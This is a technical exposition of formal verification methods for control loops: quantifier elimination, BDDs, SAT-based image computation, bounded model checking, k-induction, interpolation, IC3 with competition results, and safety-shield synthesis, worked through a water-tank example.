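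In other cases the growth depends only on the order of elimination. Suppose the x and y variables must also be eliminated. Eliminating them before the z variables adds no clauses. The definitions drop out, leaving the long clause, which disappears when z₁ is eliminated. The resulting empty formula is correct because some choice always satisfies the condition. A program that starts with the z variables builds a million clauses before reaching the same result. Goldberg and Manolios see the method's main fault as removing each variable from the whole formula in one step, even if different orders would suit different parts of the formula.

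A variable with a definition does not need to go through elimination. Since zᵢ always equals xᵢ ∧ yᵢ, a program can replace zᵢ with its definition wherever it occurs, which gives the circuit (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ) with only n + 1 gates. Testing whether a given state belongs to the set then takes one evaluation of the circuit. But checking whether the set is empty, contains an unsafe state or lies inside another set is a SAT problem, and to solve it the program has to turn the circuit into clauses again, with a variable for every gate. A checker that computes one image after another has to solve such problems each time, on a circuit that keeps growing.

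Substitution also requires the variable to have a definition. In a forward image, the action and the policy's gates have definitions, but the weather does not, and the previous state usually does not either.

### Both values at once

Expansion removes a variable that has no definition by writing out both of its values. ∃x F is true if F is true with x = 0 or with x = 1. In the tank, w = 0 leaves ¬h′ ∧ l′, which is level 1, and w = 1 leaves h′ ∧ ¬l′, which is level 2. The image is the OR of the two. Expansion works well when substitution has left only a variable or two. Each further variable doubles the formula unless the program can simplify it, so twenty variables can produce a million copies of the original. McMillan (2002) noted in *Applying SAT Methods in Unbounded Symbolic Model Checking* that checkers built on expansion usually handled only machines with no more than one input bit.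 Expansion would therefore work for the tank's single rain bit, but probably not for a gust of wind measured to 16 bits.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flow chart that tests variables in a fixed order and ends in true or false. It reduces the copying because branches that would continue identically share one continuation. To eliminate a variable, a program combines the diagrams for its two values with OR, storing intermediate results to avoid repeating work. For a given order, every Boolean function has exactly one diagram, so BDDs have the advantage over circuits that a program can check whether two sets are equal, or whether a set is empty, without a search.

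The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. For the twenty pairs, a diagram that tests each xᵢ immediately before yᵢ needs only 40 tests, although the CNF needs a million clauses. If the diagram tests all the x variables first, it needs a separate continuation for almost all of their 2²⁰ combinations.

For some sets, no variable order keeps the BDD small. McMillan describes a machine that holds n different numbers and swaps two neighbours at each step. To verify that the first two numbers always differ, a checker has to compute the set of states in which all n numbers differ. A CNF formula for that set grows with the cube of n, whereas the BDD grows exponentially in every order. A BDD-based checker ran out of its 250 megabytes of memory at n = 10, while the running time of McMillan's CNF-based method rose roughly as n to the power 4.5.

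A fixed order can also suit one part of a system and not another. Goldberg and Manolios give the example of a formula that reduces to H when a certain bit is 0 and to G when it is 1. Every order that keeps the diagram for H small makes the diagram for G large. A controller with two operating modes could easily have this structure.

BDDs are one case of knowledge compilation, which means translating a formula once into a form that makes later operations cheap. Another such form is decomposable negation normal form, or DNNF, in which parts joined by "and" never share a variable and negation applies only to single variables. In DNNF, a program eliminates w in one pass, by replacing both w and ¬w with true. The first step of the tank in this form is

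(¬w ∧ ¬h′ ∧ l′) ∨ (w ∧ h′ ∧ ¬l′)

and striking out the weather leaves levels 1 and 2. The expense lies in the translation, which can itself be exponential, and afterwards negation may be expensive too.

### One solution after another

Another way to compute an image is to collect solutions from a SAT solver, which returns them one at a time. The program finds a solution of F, records its values for Y, adds a blocking clause that rules those values out, and repeats until no solution is left. For the tank, the solver might first return a dry step to level 1 (h′ = 0, l′ = 1), which the clause h′ ∨ ¬l′ blocks. It then returns the wet step to level 2 (h′ = 1, l′ = 0), which ¬h′ ∨ l′ blocks, and no solutions remain.

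This works well if Y has few possible values, even when X is large, but it fails when Y has many. If twenty state bits can take any value, there are about a million solutions to block, one at a time unless a single clause can block a group of them. *Partial Quantifier Elimination And Property Generation* (Goldberg, 2023) explains why such clauses tend to be long. A proof that some values of Y have no solution typically uses only a few clauses of F, so it covers many other values. But to show that a solution exists, the program has to satisfy every clause of F, which usually involves nearly all the variables in Y.

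McMillan modified a SAT solver so that it works out short blocking clauses from the reasons for each result. His example is the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ c, which he converts to CNF. The solver looks for an assignment that makes the formula false and finds a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. It then traces the implications backwards. The formula is false because a ∧ b and c are both false, and a ∧ b is false because b is. The value of a plays no part, so the solver adds the clause b ∨ c, which rules out every assignment with b = c = 0. The next assignment it finds is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0. This time the reasons are a = 0 and c = 0, and the clause is a ∨ c. No remaining assignment makes the formula false, so the search ends with

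(b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ c)

In CNF, it is easy to remove a universal quantifier, ∀, which means "for every value of". If b ∨ c must be true for every value of b, then c must be true, so a program can delete the literals b and ¬b wherever they occur. The example becomes c ∧ (a ∨ c), which is equivalent to c. The modified solver deletes these literals as soon as it derives each clause. Otherwise it might build an exponentially large formula that shrinks to a single clause once the literals are deleted.

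An image has an existential quantifier, which takes extra steps to eliminate. Since ∃X F is the negation of ∀X ¬F, the program can start from ¬F, remove X by deleting literals, and negate the result. Negating an AND of clauses gives an OR of cubes, where a cube is an AND of literals, so the answer is correct but in disjunctive normal form (DNF) instead of clauses. For the tank, ∀X ¬F is the two blocking clauses from before, (h′ ∨ ¬l′) ∧ (¬h′ ∨ l′), and its negation is (¬h′ ∧ l′) ∨ (h′ ∧ ¬l′).

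McMillan did not need the detour because he worked backwards from the property. To find the states from which every step is safe, he substituted the next-state functions into the safety condition and then removed the inputs with ∀. For the careful tank, the condition ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′ becomes ¬h ∨ ¬l, so every level except 3 is safe for one more step, whatever the weather.

He compared the method with BDDs on problems from the verification of one unit of Sun's PicoJava II microprocessor. The SAT-based method was faster in 11 cases, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, and BDDs were faster in 7. But BDDs took much less time in total, because the SAT-based method was very slow on some problems. He recommended trying the SAT-based method for a short time and then switching to BDDs, which seems reasonable because the two fail on different problems. His SAT-based program was slower than necessary because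 it rebuilt a large data structure for every solution, but his timings left out a clean-up of the resulting clauses.

### From cubes back to clauses

*Existential Quantification as Incremental SAT* (Brauer, King and Kriener, 2011) converts ∃X F to CNF with an unmodified SAT solver. The method has two phases, and both search for cubes.

In the first phase, the program replaces each variable y in Y with two new ones. One is 1 if the cube contains y, the other is 1 if it contains ¬y, and a clause prevents both from being 1. If both are 0, the cube leaves y open. A solution then gives a cube and values of X that satisfy F for all values of the open variables. A sorting network counts the literals in the cube, so the program can search for cubes with one literal, then two, and so on. Short cubes cover more states, and finding them first avoids many longer ones. For the tank, no cube with one literal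 works, and the cubes with two literals that work are ¬h′ ∧ l′ and h′ ∧ ¬l′.

The second phase negates the DNF from the first, which gives a CNF formula for the states outside the image. The program searches this formula for cubes in the same way and finds h′ ∧ l′ and ¬h′ ∧ ¬l′. Each cube covers only states outside the image, so its negation is a clause that every state in the image satisfies. The negations are ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′ and h′ ∨ l′, the same clauses that resolution gave.

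A user can stop the second phase early. The formula then lacks some clauses and allows states that the loop cannot enter, but a safety proof that uses this over-approximation is still valid. This helps in cases like the twenty pairs, where the first phase can finish with 20 cubes but the second would need a million clauses. Stopping the first phase early is not safe, because the missing cubes may contain reachable states.

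Brauer and colleagues tested the method on standard circuits and on blocks of microcontroller code. They compared it with plain enumeration and with a hybrid that uses the same first phase but converts the cubes to clauses with a BDD. Four of the circuits show the range of results:

| Circuit | Variables kept | Solutions, plain enumeration | Cubes | Clauses, SAT / BDD | Total seconds, SAT / BDD |
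|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (s344) | 20 | 65,792 | 512 | 16 / 16 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Adder (74283) | 14 | 512 | 512 | 98 / 270 | 0.17 / 0.10 |
| Arithmetic unit (74181) | 22 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 686 / 476 | 8.6 / 2.8 |
| Mixed logic (s1196) | 28 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 570 / 822 | 16.7 / 17.0 |

On the multiplier, short cubes cut enumeration time from 12.8 seconds to 0.07 seconds. They saved nothing on the other three circuits, because every solution needed its own cube. Neither way of producing the clauses is clearly better. The times come from a laptop of that period and would be shorter now, but the numbers of cubes and clauses do not depend on the machine.

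The most important figure may be the number of variables kept, which was never above 28. One of the microcontroller formulas had 18,658 variables and 61,696 clauses, and the method still reduced it to 24 variables in under a fifth of a second. This suggests that thousands of gates inside a learned controller's policy need not be a problem if the state fits into a few dozen bits. The same inference does not extend to a state with hundreds of bits.

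### Recording where a variable stops mattering

Enumeration also does badly on a system made of independent parts. In a system of thirty careful tanks, each with its own weather, every tank is at level 1 or 2 after the first step. Sixty clauses, two per tank, are enough to describe this, but an enumerator has to list more than a billion combinations. Shorter cubes don't help, because each cube has to fix both bits of every tank. Resolution handles this system easily because clauses from different tanks share no variables, but it has to use a single order of elimination.

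Goldberg and Manolios designed dependency sequents to combine the strengths of both. Their program branches on the values of variables, as a SAT solver does, and derives new clauses by resolution. It also keeps dependency sequents, each of which records that a variable x is redundant under a given partial assignment. This means that the program could drop all clauses containing x without changing the meaning of ∃X F. An ordinary learned clause can record that a branch has no solution, but not that a branch has one and therefore needs no more work.

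The tank's four clauses with w show the procedure. The program branches on h′ and l′:

- With h′ = 0 and l′ = 0, one clause requires w and another requires ¬w. The program resolves them, adds h′ ∨ l′, and records that w is redundant here, because the new clause already makes the formula false.
- With h′ = 0 and l′ = 1, the clauses that are not yet true contain only ¬w. Setting w to 0 satisfies them, so w is redundant and no new clause is necessary.
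- With h′ = 1 and l′ = 0, they contain only w, and w is redundant for the same reason.
- With h′ = 1 and l′ = 1, there is a conflict again, which adds ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′.

Two records that differ only in the value of one variable can then merge into a record without that variable. Merging on l′ shows that w is redundant for h′ = 0 and for h′ = 1, and merging on h′ shows that w is redundant everywhere. The program drops the four clauses that contain w, and the two new clauses are the image.

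With thirty tanks, a record about one tank's weather usually involves only that tank's bits, so it remains valid regardless of the other tanks. In an experiment with copies of a small circuit, an enumeration program that Andy King supplied took 10.5 seconds for ten copies and did not finish fifteen within an hour. The program with dependency sequents handled 500 copies, with 2,000 variables, in about two seconds, even when it chose branching variables at random.

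Goldberg and Manolios also computed the first image, as was done for the tank, for 758 circuits from a 2010 hardware model checking competition. With a limit of one minute per circuit, enumeration finished 425, a refined form of variable-by-variable elimination finished 561, and dependency sequents finished 664. A policy written as gates and joined to discrete dynamics gives a formula of the same kind, though none of these circuits is a learned controller.

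BDDs did better on complete safety checks, which take more than one image. In *Quantifier Elimination via Clause Redundancy*, Goldberg and Manolios ran the same 758 problems backwards from the unsafe states with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Their original program solved 247, and a new version, which records the redundancy of single clauses instead of whole variables, solved 258. A BDD-based checker solved 374. It probably could have solved more if Goldberg and Manolios had not made it represent the transition relation as a single diagram to keep the comparison even. McMillan thought BDDs were unlikely to have finished any of his benchmarks without splitting that relation into parts.

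The BDD-based checker timed out on 66 of the problems that dependency sequents solved, so running both would have solved at least 440 problems. The programs that used dependency sequents discarded each record after merging it, whereas BDD packages reuse earlier results. The researchers expected a large gain from reusing the records but had not yet achieved it.

### Taking out only some of the clauses

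Full elimination removes the quantifier from the entire formula. Goldberg and Manolios (2014), in *Partial Quantifier Elimination*, propose removing it from a few clauses only. They split the formula into F and G and look for a formula F\*(Y) such that

F\* ∧ ∃X G is equivalent to ∃X (F ∧ G)

If F is small and G is large, this can be much easier, because the program can leave most of G alone and only has to make the clauses of F redundant, together with any new clauses it derives from them.

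The approach is particularly useful for working backwards from unsafe states. Let F be true when the next state is unsafe, and let G be the transition formula. Taking out F leaves only the statement that the current state has a successor under the quantifier. In a correct encoding every state has one, so the program can drop this statement, and F\* is the complete answer. For the careful tank, F is h′ ∧ l′ and F\* is h ∧ l, which means that only a tank already at level 3 can be at level 3 one step later. The check that every state has a successor is therefore also useful here, because dropping the statement is wrong if the encoding fails the check.

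Going forwards, the remainder means that the new state has a predecessor, which may not be true. Under the faulty policy, for example, no level leads to level 0. If a program takes the initial set out of the formula for the first step, one valid answer for F\* is ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′, which allows levels 0, 1 and 2. The remainder excludes level 0, so the two together give the true image, which is levels 1 and 2. Goldberg proves that F\* on its own is always an over-approximation. Here it is enough to show that the first step cannot cause an overflow.

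In backward checks of the 758 competition problems, again with 2,000 seconds each, partial elimination solved 279 and full elimination 258. On the 253 that both solved, partial elimination took 4,652 seconds and full elimination 8,528. The effect varied a lot between problems: partial elimination cut the time for one check from 1,368 seconds to under 8, but raised it for another from 33 to 104. It still solved far fewer problems than the BDD-based checker, which solved 374.

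Goldberg later described a simpler algorithm that removes one clause C at a time using only a SAT solver. It looks for an assignment that satisfies all the other clauses and violates C. If there is none, C is redundant and no more work is needed. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the values of Y from that assignment and checks whether the full formula has a solution with them. If not, it adds a short clause over Y that gives the reason. If so, it blocks those values and continues. It never looks at values of Y for which the other clauses already imply C. For many formulas, it therefore never has to block a satisfiable case and can handle very large problems. When it does have to block one, it produces the same long blocking clauses as ordinary enumeration. An improved version often shortens these clauses by proving only that C is redundant, whereas the simple version in effect proves that every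 clause is.

Partial elimination has no slow but reliable fallback like the one resolution provides for the full problem. The obvious procedure, which replaces each clause of F with everything that follows from resolving it with the other clauses until only variables in Y remain, can return to a set of clauses it has already processed and so run forever. Goldberg and Manolios's program avoids this by branching. The details are easy to get wrong, and their first published description of the algorithm left out a case, although they say the program they tested handled it correctly. Such an error in a program could remove reachable states from an image, so the result of an elimination needs an independent check before a safety claim relies on it.

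## From one step to every step

A single image contains the states that the loop can enter in its first step. A safety claim covers runs of any length, so a checker has to keep taking images until it has every reachable state. The forward algorithm does this with a growing set R:

1. Let R be the initial set.
2. If R contains an unsafe state, stop. The system is unsafe.
3. Compute the image of R.
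4. If the image adds no state to R, stop. The system is safe. Otherwise, add the image to R and go back to step 2.

The algorithm reaches the fixed point when an image adds no new states. It must stop, because there are finitely many states and every round before the last adds at least one. The checker can save work by taking the image of only the newest states in R, since it already has the successors of the others.

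For the careful tank, R starts as level 0, and the first image adds levels 1 and 2. No step leaves these three levels, so the second image adds nothing. The algorithm stops with R containing levels 0, 1 and 2, which is the formula ¬h ∨ ¬l.

This formula is an inductive invariant, meaning that it contains the initial states and no transition leaves it. It also excludes level 3, so it proves that the careful policy never causes an overflow. Checking it is easier than finding it. Level 0 satisfies the formula, and a SAT solver can confirm that no transition leaves it by showing that

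(¬h ∨ ¬l) ∧ T ∧ h′ ∧ l′

has no solution, where T is the eight clauses of the careful tank. If l is 0, those clauses make h′ equal to w and l′ equal to ¬w, so h′ and l′ can't both be 1. If l is 1, h′ equals h, which has to be 0.

With the faulty policy, the first image again adds levels 1 and 2. But rain at level 1 now takes the tank to level 3, so the second image contains the overflow and the algorithm stops. If the checker has stored each round's states separately, it can work back from level 3 through level 1 to level 0 and recover the dry-then-wet run.

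### Working backwards

The backward algorithm starts with the unsafe set and, in each round, adds its predecessors, the states from which one step can lead into the set. If the set comes to include an initial state, the system is unsafe. If a round adds nothing and the set contains no initial state, the system is safe.

Under the faulty policy, the next high bit is l ∨ w, and the next low bit is 1 exactly when l and w are equal. The tank therefore overflows in the next step if

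(l ∨ w) ∧ (l = w)

In dry weather this is false, and in rain it reduces to l, so the predecessors of overflow are levels 1 and 3, where l = 1. In the second round, the checker computes the levels from which the next low bit can be 1. That only requires l = w, and at every level one of the two kinds of weather satisfies this condition. The set now contains all four levels, including level 0, so the policy is unsafe. Under the careful policy, only level 3 leads to level 3, so the first round adds nothing and the proof is complete.

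Backward search often takes less computation because substitution can remove every bit of the next state, leaving only the disturbances to eliminate. Forward search usually has to eliminate the old state as well. But backward search can spend most of its time on states that the loop never enters, including bit patterns that represent no state. Forward search tends to do better when few states are reachable, and backward search tends to do better when the unsafe set soon stops growing.

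The number of rounds can be very large in either direction. An n-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at every step goes through all 2ⁿ values, and each image adds only one of them. A 40-bit counter therefore needs more than a trillion rounds, which would take about 35 years at a millisecond each. A controller with a long delay contains such a counter. If a pump has to rest for an hour and the loop runs a thousand times a second, the search needs 3.6 million rounds to get through one rest period.

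The reachability diameter is what matters. It is the number of steps needed to reach the most distant reachable state, and it can be small even when there are many bits. For example, a register that can take any value at each step has a diameter of 1, however wide it is.

### Two early programs and their limits

Abdulla, Bjesse and Eén (2000), in *Symbolic Reachability Analysis Based on SAT-Solvers*, adapted both algorithms to work with SAT solvers instead of BDDs. Their program, FixIt, stores each set as a circuit with shared parts. It removes variables by substitution where it can and by expansion where it must, and then uses a SAT solver for the stopping tests. They compared it with two BDD-based checkers, VIS and SMV, on three kinds of circuit:

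| Circuit | Forward (s) | Backward (s) | BDD-based checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, output bit 8 | 493 | 225 | out of memory |
| Barrel shifter, 7 registers | 5,507 | 0.4 | out of memory from 6 registers (SMV) |
| Barrel shifter, 50 registers | no result | 502 | no result |
| Swapper, 13 cells | 727 | over 2 hours | under 1 second |

The task was to show that each output bit of the multiplier, which takes two 16-bit numbers, matches that of a reference circuit. Each additional bit multiplied forward time by about five and backward time by about four, so newer machines would finish only a few more bits.

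The barrel shifter rotates the contents of a set of registers. With 50 registers of 6 bits and a fixed set of the same size for comparison, it has about 600 bits. Backward search still succeeded in a single round, as with the careful tank, because no state outside the unsafe set leads into it. This suggests that the number of bits alone does not predict difficulty well.

The swapper is a row of one-bit cells in which at most one neighbouring pair can swap values per step. The question is whether 1s packed at one end can all move to the other. They can, but with 13 cells it takes 42 steps. By then FixIt's circuits had grown too large, whereas VIS took 90 seconds for 40 cells.

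The program by Grumberg, Schuster and Yadgar (2004), in *Memory Efficient All-Solutions SAT Solver and its Application for Reachability Analysis*, collects the states of each image one solution at a time. It doesn't need blocking clauses within an image, because it backtracks through the next-state values in an order that never returns to one it has covered. Memory use in the solver therefore doesn't grow with the number of solutions. The formula for each image excludes states from earlier rounds, and a separate program compresses the results. Grumberg and colleagues tried it on standard test circuits, in which each flip-flop stores one bit of state:

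| Circuit | Flip-flops | Images computed | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s208.1 | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| s1196 | 18 | 3 | 2,615 |
| s526 | 21 | 151 | 8,868 |
| s953 | 29 | 10 | 504 |
| s1269 | 37 | 1 | not completed |
| s9234 | 228 | 111 | not completed |
| s38584 | 1,452 | 4 | not completed |

The smallest of these, s208.1, needed the most images because it gains a single state per round, as the counter does. Grumberg and colleagues completed the search for 22 circuits with 5 to 29 flip-flops, each in five seconds or less. They could not complete it for seven circuits with 37 to 1,452 flip-flops, and the 111 images for s9234 took almost three days.

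### Running the loop on every state

None of the 22 completed circuits has more than 8,868 reachable states, so elimination may be unnecessary. A program can instead run the loop from every state it reaches. It keeps a list of states to process and one bit per possible state to mark those already reached. For each state on the list, it tries every disturbance and adds any new successor to the list.

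With 20 state bits and 16 possible disturbances, this takes at most 2²⁰ × 16 evaluations, or about 17 million. At a million evaluations per second, the program finishes within about 17 seconds, and its record of seen states fits into 128 kilobytes. It can call the deployed policy directly, so the policy needs no encoding. A large diameter does not add work, because the program processes each state only once. For example, a 20-bit counter without disturbances takes about a million evaluations rather than a million image computations.

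Few methods improve on explicit enumeration for a controller this small, but enumeration becomes impractical as the number of bits grows. With 40 state bits and the same 16 disturbances, the bound is 2⁴⁴ evaluations, which would take more than six months at that rate. The actual time may be much shorter if few states are reachable, but the program still has to try every disturbance in each state it reaches. If the disturbances take 30 bits, each state needs about a billion evaluations. Symbolic methods handle large numbers of disturbances better, and McMillan reports that his SAT-based method verified examples with hundreds of input bits.

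### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking looks for a failure within k steps. It joins k copies of the transition formula, each with its own disturbance, and adds the condition that one of the states is unsafe:

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, w₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, wₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Bad(s) is true for unsafe states. Any solution is a complete failing run, including the disturbances, and there are no quantifiers to eliminate. For the faulty tank, the formula has no solution for k = 0 or k = 1, but it has one for k = 2, with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1.

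The formula grows in proportion to k, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. Abdulla and colleagues tested a bounded model checker on the swapper. It took 990 seconds with 7 cells, where the shortest solution has 12 steps. With 8 cells and 16 steps, it did not finish in two hours, although FixIt's forward search took 4 seconds.

If there is no solution up to k, the system could still fail later, so the result is a proof only if k is at least the diameter. According to TU Graz's lecture slides *SAT-Based Model Checking*, finding the smallest sufficient k is as hard as model checking itself, and the simple bounds are typically very large. One such bound is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. McMillan gives the example of an n-bit register, for which this bound is 2ⁿ even though the diameter is 1. On the multiplier, FixIt was faster when it unrolled the circuit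 than when it computed sets of states. But Abdulla and colleagues could not establish the diameter, so they counted the unrolled checks as only partial verification.

Goldberg proposes a test for the diameter based on partial quantifier elimination. It starts from the formula for k steps and adds a second copy of the initial-set clauses, applied to the state after the first step. The first step then no longer matters, so the formula describes the states reachable in k − 1 steps. If dropping the copy does not change the set of final states, the k-th step adds no new states and the diameter is below k. The test requires a model in which the system can stay in the same state for a step. The copy is a small part of the formula, so proving it redundant may be much easier than computing either set of states, but Goldberg writes that getting the full benefit requires better solvers.

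### Proofs without the reachable set

A safety proof needs an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states, and the exact reachable set is only one candidate. A much larger set often has a much shorter description. Suppose a four-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, returning to 0 after 14, and the unsafe value is 15. The forward algorithm needs eight rounds to list the even values, and the backward algorithm needs eight to list the odd ones. With n bits, each needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. But the one-literal clause ¬b₀, which is true when the lowest bit is 0, is an inductive invariant for any number of bits.

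k-induction strengthens the property by looking at several steps together. A bounded check first shows that the first k states of every run are safe. A second query looks for k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by an unsafe state. If that query has no solution either, the system is safe, because the first unsafe state in any run would have to follow k safe ones.

For the careful tank, k = 1 is enough, because only level 3 leads to level 3. The counter needs k = 8, because the values 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 are all safe and lead to 15. None of these odd values is reachable, but the second query cannot exclude them. If a disturbance could make the counter pause, 13 might repeat any number of times before 15, and no k would be enough. Requiring all the states in the sequence to differ fixes this, but adds a constraint for every pair of states.

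Interpolation keeps the forward algorithm but replaces each image with a simpler set that contains it. Suppose A(X, Y) and B(Y, Z) contradict each other and share only the variables Y. An interpolant is a formula I(Y) that follows from A and contradicts B. In a safety check, A encodes one step of the loop from the initial set, Y is the state after that step, and B encodes the condition that Y is unsafe or leads to an unsafe state within a few more steps. If A ∧ B has no solution, a program can extract I from the SAT solver's proof.

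The interpolant I includes the whole image, because it follows from A, and none of its states can lead to a failure within the steps that B covers. The algorithm adds I to its set and repeats the process from there until it finds no new states. Since the set may include unreachable states, a failure found after the first round can be a false alarm. After such a failure, the algorithm starts again with more steps in B.

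Goldberg notes that eliminating X from A also gives an interpolant, but usually a prohibitively large one. In the careful tank, the exact first image has two clauses, h′ ∨ l′ and ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′. The second clause alone is also an interpolant if B encodes that the next level is 3, and that clause is already inductive.

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability or PDR, builds an invariant clause by clause and never unrolls the loop. It keeps a series of frames F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ is the initial set, and each later frame Fᵢ is a set of clauses that every state reachable within i steps satisfies. When the newest frame contains a state from which one step leads to failure, IC3 tries to exclude that state with a clause c. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, give the query it uses:

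F ∧ c ∧ T ∧ ¬c′

Here F is the frame before the newest, and c′ is the clause applied to the next state. If there is no solution, no step from a state satisfying both F and c leads to a state that c excludes, so IC3 can add c to the newest frame. Otherwise, the solution contains a predecessor, which IC3 has to exclude first. If a chain of predecessors goes back to an initial state, the chain is a real counterexample. If two neighbouring frames become equal, no transition leaves them, and their clauses form an inductive invariant.

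Excluding one state at a time would take far too long, so IC3 tries to shorten each clause before adding it. It drops literals for as long as the query has no solution and the initial states satisfy the clause. In the counter, the state before 15 is 13, or 1101 in binary, and the clause that excludes it is

¬b₃ ∨ ¬b₂ ∨ b₁ ∨ ¬b₀

If IC3 drops the first three literals, the remaining clause ¬b₀ excludes every odd value and completes the proof. This also works with 40 bits. If IC3 drops the literals in a different order, it might instead keep ¬b₃, which is true after one step but false after four, when the counter reaches 8. It then has to learn more clauses. The program in the paper, rIC3, puts more effort into shortening a clause when a state is hard to exclude. In tests on 840 hardware problems, its IC3 engine solved 606 with this adjustment and 590 with a fixed strategy.

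Some systems have no short invariant made of clauses over the state bits. For example, if the strongest invariant is that both bits are 1 in at least one of twenty pairs, expressing it in such clauses takes about a million of them. rIC3 has an option that lets clauses also refer to gates inside the circuit, which can make an invariant much shorter. With this option, rIC3 solved some problems that it couldn't solve otherwise, but the total number solved fell from 606 to 564.

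### Which methods lead now

The Hardware Model Checking Competition compares these programs on the same machines, with an hour per problem. For the 2025 edition, the organisers removed problems that every entrant had solved within ten seconds. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* that rIC3 won the track for safety properties of circuits described bit by bit, solving 274 of the 330 problems with 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples. In this track, an answer counted only if another program could confirm it. A related program, rIC3-multi, came second with 266 answers, and Supercar came third with 255. rIC3 also won the track that presented the same 330 problems as operations on whole binary numbers, solving 267.

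rIC3 had won both tracks in 2024 as well, with a version that ran 16 threads side by side. Eleven used IC3 with different settings, four used bounded model checking, and one used k-induction. Su and colleagues describe rival entries as similar combinations. The reason for combining methods is clear from their own tests of single engines on the 840 problems. Avy, which combines IC3 with interpolation, solved 488, far fewer than rIC3's 606, but 29 of its solutions were to problems that no other engine solved.

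For a single property of a controller that is too large to enumerate, these results favour running bounded model checking and IC3 before computing the full reachable set. But the competition problems are mostly hardware designs, and a learned policy may lack the regular structure that helps IC3 find short clauses. Su and colleagues also write that rIC3 is relatively inefficient on arithmetic, which is a concern for policies that choose actions by comparing weighted sums.

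### When the whole set is worth computing

IC3 stops at the first invariant that excludes the unsafe states. That invariant may include many states that the loop never enters, so it can't be used to show that some other unsafe set is reachable. The exact reachable set R can, because any solution to R ∧ Bad is a state that some run enters. If there is no solution, the property holds. Once R is available, each further property takes one SAT query, whereas IC3 would normally need a new search. The HWMCC (2025) competition rules likewise split a design with several properties into separate problems. For a handful of properties, IC3 probably still takes less computation. Computing R makes more sense for hundreds of properties, or when engineers expect to add requirements later.

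Designing a shield is another reason to compute a full set, in this case a backward one. A shield has to check any action the policy might propose in any state, so a proof that one policy is safe from one initial set is not enough. The designer needs the set of all states in which some action avoids failure whatever the disturbance.

A full backward set also shows how much of the state space is safe. The careful tank is safe from three of its four levels, whereas the faulty one can overflow from all four. This could help an engineer compare two versions of a policy that both fail from the initial state, since one may fail from far fewer states than the other. The comparison requires counting the states in each set, which is easy with a BDD but, as Abdulla and colleagues point out, probably harder than SAT in general. An invariant from IC3 gives only a lower bound on the number of safe states,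 because some of the states it excludes may also be safe.

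## Computing and checking a shield

A shield sits between a controller and its environment and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Shield synthesis computes a shield from a model of the environment and a safety requirement. Shield verification proves that an existing, possibly learned, shield keeps the loop safe. Verification needs only the reachability methods described so far, but synthesis involves a harder kind of formula.

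### The safety game

Synthesis treats the control loop as a game in which the controller picks the actions and the environment picks the disturbances, trying to cause a failure. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to compute it. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards, adding a state only if every available action gives the environment a way into the set. At the fixed point, when no more states can be added, the states outside the set form the winning region.

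Written the other way round, the algorithm starts with W as the set of safe states and in each round keeps the states for which

W(s) ∧ ∃a ∀w W(f(s, a, w))

is true. Some action must lead back into W under every disturbance. For the water tank without any policy, the moves are:

| Current level | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

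W starts as levels 0, 1 and 2. Switching the pump off at any of them leads to another of them in all weather, so all three survive the first round and W is already the fixed point. The shield then allows an action if every possible result lies in W. At level 0 it allows both actions, and at levels 1 and 2 it allows only "do not pump". If the bit a is 1 when the pump actually runs, the shield is

(¬a ∨ ¬h) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬l)

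When the replacement action is "do not pump", the shield blocks the faulty policy from pumping at level 1 but allows pumping at level 0. The shielded policy is therefore identical to the careful policy.

Most shields have to look further ahead than this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states because it tracks the valve's recent history as well as the level. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and the valve could not be closed sooner.

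### Why existential elimination is not enough

An image describes only what can happen, so all its quantifiers are existential. The safety game has ∃ for the action and ∀ for the disturbance. If an engineer used ∃ for both, the shield would allow any action that is safe in at least one kind of weather. Pumping at level 1 is safe when it is dry, so the shield would leave the faulty policy unchanged.

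A program can get ∀ from existential elimination by negating before and after it. For the tank, it first asks whether some weather leads to level 3. Eliminating w gives

(a ∧ h) ∨ (a ∧ l) ∨ (h ∧ l)

which is true when at least two of the three bits are 1. The negation describes the actions that are safe in all weather:

(¬a ∨ ¬h) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬l) ∧ (¬h ∨ ¬l)

The first two clauses are the shield. To find the surviving states, the program eliminates a from all three clauses. Since a appears only in negated form, no two clauses can be resolved on it, and both clauses containing ¬a drop out. The remaining clause, ¬h ∨ ¬l, holds at levels 0, 1 and 2.

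The negation takes no work here, but a larger game needs one in every round, and converting the result back into clauses can produce exponentially many clauses. BDDs have an advantage in this setting because negating one only requires swapping its true and false leaves.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. Suppose the tank must not run dry either, so levels 0 and 3 are both unsafe and W starts as levels 1 and 2. The first round removes level 1, because pumping may lead to level 3 and not pumping may lead to level 0. The second round removes level 2, because its only safe action can lead to level 1. The winning region is empty, so no shield exists.

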